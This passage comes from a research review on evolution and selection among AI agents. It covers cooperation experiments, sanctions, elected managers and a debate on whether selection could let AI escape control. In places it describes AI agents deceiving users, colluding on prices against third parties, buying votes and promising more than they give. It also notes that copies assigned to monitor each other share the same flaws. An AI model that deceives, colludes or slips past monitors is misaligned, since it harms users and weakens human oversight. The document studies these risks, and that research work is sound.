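With *f* = 0.5, the loss is 0.19, which makes the lineage's typical growth factor about 18 per cent smaller than it could be. If the agents test variants of themselves with an evaluator that wrongly puts the chance of the first state at 60 per cent, they settle at *f* = 0.6, where the growth factor is still about 9 per cent below its best. If they test more variants, they reach the wrong answer sooner. Selection on actual outcomes can correct the error, but may take a long time.

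Boudry doubts that greater ability makes a system harder to control. Chess computers have improved for decades and now far outplay the best humans, but nobody has found them harder to control. This is a fair objection to the claim that ability alone leads to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess does not help it get around a restriction. An agent that writes code and uses other computers is being selected for skills that could help it do so.

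The two sides also disagree about deception. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives a system leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that training produces only the appearance of deception. He defines deception as biologists do, as false information that benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. He argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry's definition is more useful for the question of cheating, but whether deployed models meet it depends on how developers train later models. If they train the next model on conversations that users rated highly, and deception raised some of those ratings, then the deception affects the next model.

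### When whole groups have descendants

Müller and colleagues also suggest that AI shows early signs of a major transition. Systems are becoming more complex, developers have found new ways to pass on and combine parts of models, and teams of agents are beginning to work as units. They say two features are missing, because AI systems do not maintain themselves and their evolution is not yet open-ended. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

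West and colleagues' definition gives another reason to doubt that AI agents meet the conditions. They define a transition as joining units that once reproduced independently, and the AI instances in a firm's team never did. The team can work smoothly without having suppressed any conflict.

Paul Rainey, one of the biologists behind the bacterial mats, looks for a transition elsewhere, in the joining of humans and AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he describes three ways in which the two could become more closely tied:

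- **Persistence without descent.** A central AI system keeps being retrained and updated but does not reproduce. Rainey thinks that today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system can accumulate improvements and change the conditions under which humans evolve, but it does not form a new individual with them.
- **AI lineages of their own.** AI systems reproduce independently and become partners of humans, as in an egalitarian transition. Their interests may diverge, so the partnership would need controls such as policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.
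- **Inheritance within families.** Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. The human and the AI system then have descendants as a pair, and selection can act on the pair.

The third route needs no advanced technology. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough. But the pairs would also need heritable differences in how many descendants they leave. Families today pass on phones and accounts, which falls far short of this.

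Rainey's example of the firm is the most relevant to conflict among agents. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines and knowledge in AI systems that others could copy into a new business, the new firm might resemble the old one closely enough to count as its offspring. Competition between firms would then select among whole teams of agents. A firm whose agents waste computing time competing with one another would leave fewer descendants. Starting each new firm from a single template could also work like a real bottleneck.

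This would not necessarily be good for the people in the firm. Rainey expects such firms to select and train their human staff to follow the AI systems' routines. He compares humans in a joint individual to mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but have lost most of their genes and their independence. All of this is speculative. A firm that copies its software into a branch office has not reproduced in Rainey's sense unless the branch goes on to found further firms that inherit its particular strengths and weaknesses.

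### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of the disagreements between Müller and colleagues and Boudry are about facts.

| Question | Müller and colleagues | Boudry | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does selection for ability weaken control? | Yes, because it narrows the gap that lets humans stay in charge | Not by itself, as chess computers show | Whether more capable agents evade the same restrictions more often |
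| Do many separate users select for selfish traits? | They can, even if developers select for docility | They select for many different traits, so AI systems are less likely to converge on one type | Records of which variants people copy and how those variants behave |
| Can developers weed out deceptive models? | Tests of outward behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures | Developers retrain models that appear deceptive, so such behaviour is a disadvantage | Whether deceptive behaviour declines over successive models, including in situations that developers did not test |
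| Could people contain agents that had gone feral? | Attempts to remove them would favour the hardest to remove | Probably, through a lasting arms race like the one against computer viruses | Experiments in isolated systems, although these may not predict what happens outside |

Records of descent would help most with the second question. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of powerful agents keep such records for instructions, memories, tools and weights. They also propose assessing whether an agent system can create new instances, whether changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach, such as web browsers or cloud computers. This assessment would show whether a system can evolve, and so whether it meets the first condition for a real counterpart. To check the second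 condition, developers would also have to measure how each variant affects its group's output.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Whether a million users count as breeders or as an ecosystem is partly a matter of definition, since both sides agree that no central authority directs their choices. How much caution is appropriate depends on values as well as evidence. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that excessive caution also causes harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

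## Experiments on copies and on selection among AI agents

Instances of one model share all their weights, so one might expect them to cooperate as readily as the cells of a clone. A simple check is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents decide at the same moment whether to help each other. In a common version, each agent starts with 1 point, and helping costs it 1 point and gives the other agent 2. An agent then ends up with:

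| | The other agent helps | The other agent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| It helps | 2 | 0 |
| It does not help | 3 | 1 |

Suppose two agents each choose whether to help the other. Each gets 2 points if both help and 1 if neither does, but an agent always gets 1 point more by not helping, whatever the other does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently do not cooperate when they play such games only once. Shared weights don't change the incentive, because an agent instructed to maximise its own points gains nothing from the points its copy earns. But if an agent knows that its partner reasons as it does, it might expect both of them to make the same choice, which makes helping look better.

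### Playing against a similar agent

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar their partner's reasoning and conclusions were to their own. They also told the models that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent could see the same information. They tested nine models at every score in steps of ten, with ten answers per score.

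| Model | Behaviour as the score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never helped at 0 per cent and always helped at 100 per cent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never helped |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Helped most often at 80 per cent (70 per cent of the time), then fell back to never |
| GPT-4o | Chose nearly at random, helping only slightly more often at high scores |

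Ten answers per score make the exact percentages rough, but they are plenty to establish that six models switched completely.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. Many treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that otherwise it would refuse to help. At a score of 60 per cent, helping is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and not helping is worth 1. At 40 per cent, helping is worth 0.8. In a few answers, the model instead assumed that the partner would otherwise make the opposite choice. Helping is then worth more than not helping only if the score is above 75 per cent, which may be one reason some models switched later than others.

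When the similarity score was high, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes reasoned that both agents would recognise that not helping always earns more, and that both would therefore refuse to help. The fall in its cooperation at high scores depended on the prompt. When the prompt named a test that had supposedly produced the score, cooperation rose steadily with the score and stayed high from 60 per cent upwards. When the prompt gave the percentage of difference instead of similarity, the model never helped.

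Self-interest was prominent in all the models' reasoning, and concern for the two agents' combined score was mostly absent. The models that helped apparently did so because they expected to earn more that way.

### Similarity and Hamilton's rule

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into what they call a similarity equilibrium. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability *s* and otherwise keep its current strategy. The agents are in equilibrium if no agent expects to gain from such a change. When *s* is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, in which nobody can gain by changing alone. When *s* is 1, the agents must choose the strategy that is best for them if they all use it.

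Suppose helping costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, and neither agent helps yet. An agent that starts helping pays *c*, and with probability *s* its partner starts too, which is worth *b*. Helping therefore pays when

*sb* > *c*

If both agents already help, one that stops saves *c* but loses *b* with probability *s*, so the same condition determines whether it should continue. In the game above, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the threshold for *s* is 50 per cent.

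The researchers then made help more valuable, which lowered the threshold to about 20 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always helped once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behaviour. When Gemini had more time to reason, it switched more sharply from never helping to always helping, as the formula predicts.

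If *r* replaces *s*, the condition becomes Hamilton's rule. The two conditions have the same form because *r*, like *s*, measures how closely an individual's behaviour correlates with its partners', as it did in the earlier example of two groups with 90 and 10 per cent cooperators. However, *r* comes from shared inheritance, while *s* comes from correlated choices.

This matters most when help goes only one way. Selection can favour a worker bee that feeds a larva and gets nothing back, because the two are related. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma gains only if its partner helps in return. Even a similarity of 100 per cent would give an instance no reason to help another that couldn't help it back. Similarity therefore can't sustain one-sided help the way relatedness does among the cells of a body. To help each other without return, the instances would need to aim for the same outcome,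 like the brain copies in Shulman's scenario.

Relatedness also works regardless of whether or how a bee or a cell reasons, while similarity works only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will do. This approach is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice, and since that choice doesn't change its partner's, it should not help. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, even at a similarity score of 100 per cent. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which more capable models tended to favour the evidential approach. If that trend continues, more models may respond to similarity.

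### More partners and meaningless scores

The models cooperated less when three agents played. Each agent could contribute 1 point, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three. A contributor thus got half a point back, a net loss of 0.5, and gave each of the others half a point. At a similarity of *s* with both partners, an agent could expect 2 × 0.5 × *s* = *s* points from their matching contributions, so the threshold for contributing was again a similarity of 50 per cent.

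Only Gemini contributed at high rates when the similarity score was 60 per cent or above. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 per cent at any score, and Claude contributed nothing. The threshold had not moved, so the difficulty must lie in how the models reasoned and not in the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50 per cent, both partners match only a quarter of the time. However, the agent also benefits when just one of them matches. If three agents are already too many for most models, telling agents that they are similar is unlikely to keep a team of hundreds cooperating.

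A more serious weakness is that some models responded to meaningless scores. In one condition, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent. Gemini and Claude treated these scores much like any others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, though when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still helped about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also helped when they were told that the similarity score was unavailable.

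Similarity scores from real tests had problems too. The researchers gave five of the models the same tests, counted how often each pair agreed, and had the pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with those scores. The pairs agreed often on questions about personality and morals, and with those scores they earned an average of about 1.7 points out of a possible 2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they agreed so rarely that they hardly ever cooperated, and they earned an average of 1.02. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity for itself, the models considered themselves similar to partners that had given different answers, and the average rose to 1.62.

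Scores like these are easy to exploit. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the five models compared, and every similarity score in the comparison was at least 62 per cent, apart from the agreement rates on the exam. Yet it refused to help at every score. A partner that helped because of such a score would get nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini would get 3 points. The questions used to measure similarity did not reveal this difference in willingness to help. A new mutant in a body poses the same problem, because its DNA matches its neighbours' almost everywhere except at the gene that makes it cheat.

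### Same model or same reasoning

An agent might cooperate with a copy of itself because they share an identity, or because it expects the copy to choose as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Agents cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so cooperation depended on the expected match between choices rather than on shared identity.

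This helps interpret experiments that only tell a model who its partner is. Kundu and colleagues mention one, *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), in which models changed their contributions to a common pool when told they were playing against their own model rather than another AI agent. According to Za and colleagues, the partner's name has this effect because the model uses it to infer how the partner will behave.

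Such inferences can go out of date. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, many of them repeated for several rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. But the developer is a poor guide to whether the next model will cooperate as its predecessor did. Within Google's Flash line, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. Part of OpenAI's decline may reflect size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Close relatives in nature seldom differ this much, because genes change little from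 parent to offspring, whereas a developer can retrain a model's behaviour between releases.

### Copies make the same mistakes

The correlation that can help copies cooperate also makes them fail together. Suppose two agents each overlook a certain kind of fault 10 per cent of the time, and one checks the other's work. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook the fault 1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both overlook it 5.5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes always coincide, both overlook it 10 per cent of the time, so the second check achieves nothing.

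Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did at a similarity of 80 per cent, so its mistakes need not always coincide. But using another company's model doesn't make mistakes independent. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers tend to make the same errors and be vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave). They warn that this could turn individual failures into a systemic risk, for example in financial markets.

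A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy from the start, including any copy assigned to watch the others. A genetically uniform insect colony is a partial parallel, since a parasite that can infect one worker can probably infect her sisters. The comparison with cancer is less favourable to AI, because a mutation that disables a cell's internal controls leaves the immune cells unharmed.

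Kundu and colleagues note that similar agents could also collude at the expense of their users or third parties. For example, if two sellers' agents each expect the other to match a high price, they have the same reason to cooperate as two agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Selection without strategy

None of the agents in these games left successors. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added inheritance and selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each market had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, all agents got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

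Agents started with 1,000 units, and those that went bankrupt disappeared. A language model wrote the instructions for each replacement by varying those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not plan around either.

The researchers also ran a neutral version without payments, removing two random agents per round and replacing them with varied copies of other random agents. They ran each version ten times.

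| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At first, an average agent lost roughly 210 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt after five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving instructions were to answer quickly and show no working. In eight of that market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but the model needs to write out its steps to get such problems right, so selection for brevity also selected for mistakes.

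Selection may not account for all of the 57-percentage-point rise in accuracy in the market with fines, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral version, which had no selection. The neutral rise could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs, or the language model may tend to make instructions more careful whenever it rewrites them. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which cooperation evolved in different directions depending on the model, had no neutral control.

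This market meets the first condition for a real counterpart, because successors inherit the differences between agents. It fails the second because the agents never dealt with one another, so none could gain by lowering the others' output. Any harm would have fallen on the customers. There were also no groups whose competition could have corrected the result.

### Small groups and large ones

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, did include groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either collective or selfish strategies for three games, then turn them into code. Each of 512 simulated users had an agent with one of these strategies. The agents played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64, and each could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

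After each generation, every user compared earnings with one other user, chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. Welfare below is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

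| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good: contributions double and everyone shares them | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk: everyone benefits if at least half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource: heavy harvesting pays now but shrinks the stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

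Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64. In groups of 4, many collective users survived in the public-good and common-resource games, and Willis and colleagues attribute their survival to selection between groups. If half of all users are collective, the chance that a random group contains only collective users is 1 in 16 for a group of 4 and about 1 in 18 quintillion for a group of 64. Small groups therefore vary much more in their share of collective users, which strengthens selection between groups.

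That explanation is incomplete for the public-good game. Random groups of 4 have an *r* of 0.25, counting each agent as a member of its own group. A contribution costs 1 and produces 2, so Hamilton's rule requires an *r* above 0.5. Agents that always contributed would therefore lose out even in the small groups. Cooperation must have survived partly because the collective strategies were conditional. Claude's and GPT's typically kept contributing if at least one of the other three agents had contributed in the last round, and Gemini's only if all three had. Such agents can stop contributing in an uncooperative group and cooperate for 20 rounds in a cooperative one, which increases the difference between groups. Some of the "selfish" strategies also cooperated, especially Gemini's, so the share of collective users understates how much cooperation survived.

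Group size also changed the incentive to contribute. A contributor to the public good gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Weaker selection between groups is therefore not the only cause of the collapse in large groups.

In the collective-risk game, collective users did not stay common even when groups were small. Once half the members contribute, further contributions are wasted, but the collective strategies often contributed anyway. An agent that held back in such a group earned more without endangering the shared benefit, so selection between groups did not act against holding back.

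These simulated users had no reputations and could not talk to each other, and their agents came from small, cheap models. The shares also depended on how strongly users preferred to copy high earners, but larger groups were riskier throughout.

### One table or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite, that larger numbers helped cooperation. The study used another version of the collective-risk game, with six agents at a table. Each agent started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the table contributed less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's savings with a fixed probability. The fair share was 20 units each, or 2 per round.

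The researchers had five models play 3,950 of these games, including some that mixed two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly the fair share regardless of the risk. Qwen3-235B usually contributed the fair share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last round.

Suppose one Qwen agent that plays this way joins five Gemini agents and the risk is 90 per cent. The group collects 118 units, 2 short of the target. Each Gemini agent has 20 units left and a 10 per cent chance of keeping them, so they are worth 2 on average. The Qwen agent has 22 left, worth 2.2 on average. That is more than anyone else in its group has, but far less than the 20 units each agent keeps in a group of six Gemini agents. In the actual games, mixed groups with one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of only Gemini agents always reached it.

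Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, a single table, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, tables would then reach the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if someone picked a model at random. In a population of 30, whose members met at many different tables, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came as soon as the population grew to seven or eight agents.

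Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups while keeping the population at 512, which makes groups more alike. Huynh and colleagues instead enlarged the population and kept groups of six, so agents in good groups could be compared with agents in bad ones. When there is only one group, such as a single table of agents or a single *Neurospora* colony per tube, there is no selection between groups, so the lowest contributor must win.

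More tables did not always help, though. At a risk of 10 per cent, selection favoured Qwen in both populations, because reaching the target was not worth the cost and the tables that paid for it had no advantage. The results for higher risks changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the models. Nobody has yet let these agents copy each other in practice.

In all of this work, individual agents were copied, and groups only influenced which ones. Huynh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which the instructions of AI agents evolved. Cooperation collapsed into defection under selection on individuals but persisted under selection on groups. A firm that copies the notes of its highest-scoring instance is selecting on individuals, while one that copies the notes of its best team is selecting on groups.

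### Programs that can steal

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how agents would reproduce. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) left that to evolution too. They started with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes. The programs met in pairs, received 24 units of energy per round and used 1 unit for every instruction. No instruction copied a whole program, so a program could reproduce only if it evolved code that wrote a copy of itself over its partner. One instruction let a program steal energy, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost.

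Self-copying programs evolved, and stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random. A program that stole heavily could drain the energy it needed to finish copying itself. Programs that did not steal built up energy reserves, and the program with more energy ran faster. Jha and colleagues call these programs cooperative, meaning only that they did not steal; they still reproduced by overwriting their partners.

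The waste involved in stealing does not fully explain why it stayed rare. In a test where they had made stealing easier to evolve, the researchers varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25 to 95 per cent, and thieves made up about a fifth of the population throughout. The timing of reproduction may also help explain the result. In a simpler model with the same payoffs throughout, defectors took over when reproduction depended on the energy agents had after an interaction, but cooperators took over when it depended on the energy they had beforehand.

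An early germline likewise determines which cells can reproduce before most of the competition among them. The firm with the greedy notes could apply the same principle by choosing at random, before a project starts, which instance's notes to pass on. An instance would then gain no extra successors by reserving computing time. But the firm could no longer select the most useful notes, unless it compared whole teams.

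When some programs received much more energy than others, well-mixed populations, in which programs met at random, ended up with simple programs and little energy. Populations on a grid, where programs met only their immediate neighbours, kept far more energy and evolved more complex programs. A program on the grid writes its copies next to itself, so its later partners are often its own relatives. This is a counterpart of the kinship that arises when daughter cells stay together, but it depends on agents reproducing locally and meeting mainly their own descendants, which agents that deal with strangers across the internet don't do.

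## Experiments on sanctions and shared rewards among AI agents

In most of the games so far, an agent could respond to a selfish partner only by refusing to cooperate in return. Other experiments have let agents fine free-riders, reward contributors, agree on contracts or elect a manager. Many of them use the public goods game, in which each of *N* agents receives *e* tokens and puts *c* of them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *m* and divides it equally, so each agent ends up with

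(*e* − *c*) + *m* × (total contributions) / *N*

Suppose seven agents have 20 tokens each and *m* is 1.6. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so it earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

### Choosing a group that can punish

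Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game for 15 rounds and let the agents choose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend up to 20 further tokens on punishing or rewarding others after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave the target 1. The design came from an earlier experiment with people. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

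| Participants | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
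| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less than the others. o1-mini's stated reason was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But the paper's title claims more than its data support. Contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, although the researchers ran its highest setting, like o1-preview, only once. In one-off games run by Tewolde and colleagues, the newer models that refused to cooperate did so whether or not they reasoned first. The prompts in those games told every agent to maximise its own points, so the goal in the prompt may matter more than the reasoning.

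The agents chose their own group, so the table can't show whether sanctions made them contribute. Agents that were going to contribute anyway may have preferred a group with sanctions.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Under these rules, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. If nobody had contributed or punished, each agent would have had 40 tokens, including those set aside for sanctions. Contributions by o3-mini agents at high effort should have raised this to 47.5, but the agents averaged 37. Punishment apparently destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round, exceeding the 7.5 that contributions had added.

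### Fines that did not raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared the same game with and without punishment. Four agents played ten rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent. When people play this version, the option to punish raises final-round contributions from roughly 3 tokens to 15. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, and found that the option slightly reduced final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

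One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong targets. An agent saved 0.6 tokens for each token it withheld, and each point of punishment it received took away 3. Punishment could therefore make free-riding unprofitable only if an agent received at least 0.2 extra points for each token it withheld. In three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People also sometimes punish high contributors, usually in revenge, but Teo found almost no link between an agent being punished in one round and punishing others in the next.

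The largest model did punish low contributors, by about 0.25 points for each token withheld. If those are points as the prompt defined them, the punishment was just large enough to make contributing worthwhile, but the model's contributions still did not rise. Teo's other results suggest that the agents took little account of what had happened in earlier rounds, which may be why the fines did not deter them. In the game without punishment, people's contributions fall steadily over the ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly.

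These results come from small models, and the agents' choice of targets changed with the wording of the prompt. Teo's software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

Punishment did sustain cooperation in a simulation described in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025). Eight agents dined in groups that split the bill, which gave each an incentive to order the expensive meal, and agents could copy the strategies of those with higher payoffs. However, the prompts told some agents to punish and others to defect until punished and then cooperate permanently, so the researchers had built in the response to punishment that Teo's agents lacked.

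### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared four other ways to remove the gain from cheating. They tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with three agents. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when all agents defect and 100 per cent is the payoff when all agents cooperate.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
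|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, with a record of that partner's past choices | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | Further rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | A third party that agents can ask to choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Payments between agents that depend on what they do | 80% | 100% |

A mediator makes cooperation conditional. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 2 points each if both help and 1 each if neither does. The mediator can announce that it will help on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, but will refuse to help on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Nobody can then exploit an agent that delegates, and an agent whose partner delegates earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out.

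A contract changes the payoffs directly. If an agent that refuses to help must give its partner 2 points, then refusing a helpful partner earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while helping that partner earns 2. The high payoffs are more impressive because the agents had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

Reputation did much worse than repetition, and worse still (23 per cent) when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models seem to have handled the longer records badly, since the extra information should in principle help them distinguish an agent that refused to help a cheater from one that refused to help a cooperator. These results are discouraging for agents that deal with strangers across the internet, where reputation would often be the easiest mechanism to set up.

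To get the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and calculated what would happen if models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, selection removed the few agents that still cooperated, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed those that still defected. These mechanisms took away the advantage of cheating, as policing does among honeybees.

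The simulation carried out every contract and every mediator's plan exactly. Outside a simulation, someone has to find out what each agent did and enforce any payment it owes. Tewolde and colleagues also note that universal defection remains a stable outcome under all four mechanisms.

### Managers and elected leaders

Another approach is to give one agent the power to punish. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using a public goods game with five agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Workers saw only the total in the pot, but the manager saw every contribution. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token spent took 3 from the target or gave it 3.

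Without a manager, agents running Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of their turns, and agents running Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, the Grok agents contributed in every turn and the Qwen agents in 56 to 76 per cent of turns, although the Qwen agents kept promising more than they gave. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish.

But only the groups with a manager could send messages. In a separate test with messages and no manager, Grok contributed in 95 per cent of turns and Qwen in 62 per cent, so messaging could account for most of the rise. A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed five different models and could send messages whether or not they had a manager. When the researchers removed the elected manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and hardly at all in the mix without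 it. Managers therefore helped mainly in groups with a persistent free-rider.

Small differences in this study mean little because each set-up ran only five times and results could vary widely under the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of turns in one set of runs and 55.5 per cent in another. The measure also counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude workers scored as fully cooperative under a Qwen manager even though they gave only 10 tokens each, compared with nearly 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

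Elections did little to discipline the managers. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. When managers received a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer private deals for votes, and Claude and Qwen, which already did so, offered more.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from elections. Agents harvested a shared resource that regrew after each of six rounds and collapsed if they took too much. Leaders proposed a policy, saw what each agent had harvested and reported it to the group, but could not punish anybody. Across all models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted 128.6 per cent longer. Compared with groups whose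 leader was fixed, they harvested 16.7 per cent more and the resource lasted 35.5 per cent longer.

The comparison with fixed leaders averages over good and bad leaders. The figures below are for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total harvest |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Elected | 179 |
| Fixed, told to value the group's reward as well as its own | 221 |
| Fixed, told to earn more than the others | 101 |

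Groups with the best fixed leader outperformed groups with elected leaders, and groups with the worst fixed leader did no better than leaderless groups. Elections mainly protect a group from keeping a bad leader. Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the prompts, because no agent in the leaderless groups was told to care about the group.

### What an appointed enforcer needs

In Frank's model, policing can evolve only if individuals that police leave more descendants than those that don't. An enforcer that a designer appoints doesn't need this advantage, because the designer can supply the resources it needs and keep it running however badly it does compared with the agents it watches. The designer can also impose more policing than selection would produce. In Frank's group of ten strangers, complete policing with the same fitness penalty would raise average fitness from 0.28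 to 0.5.

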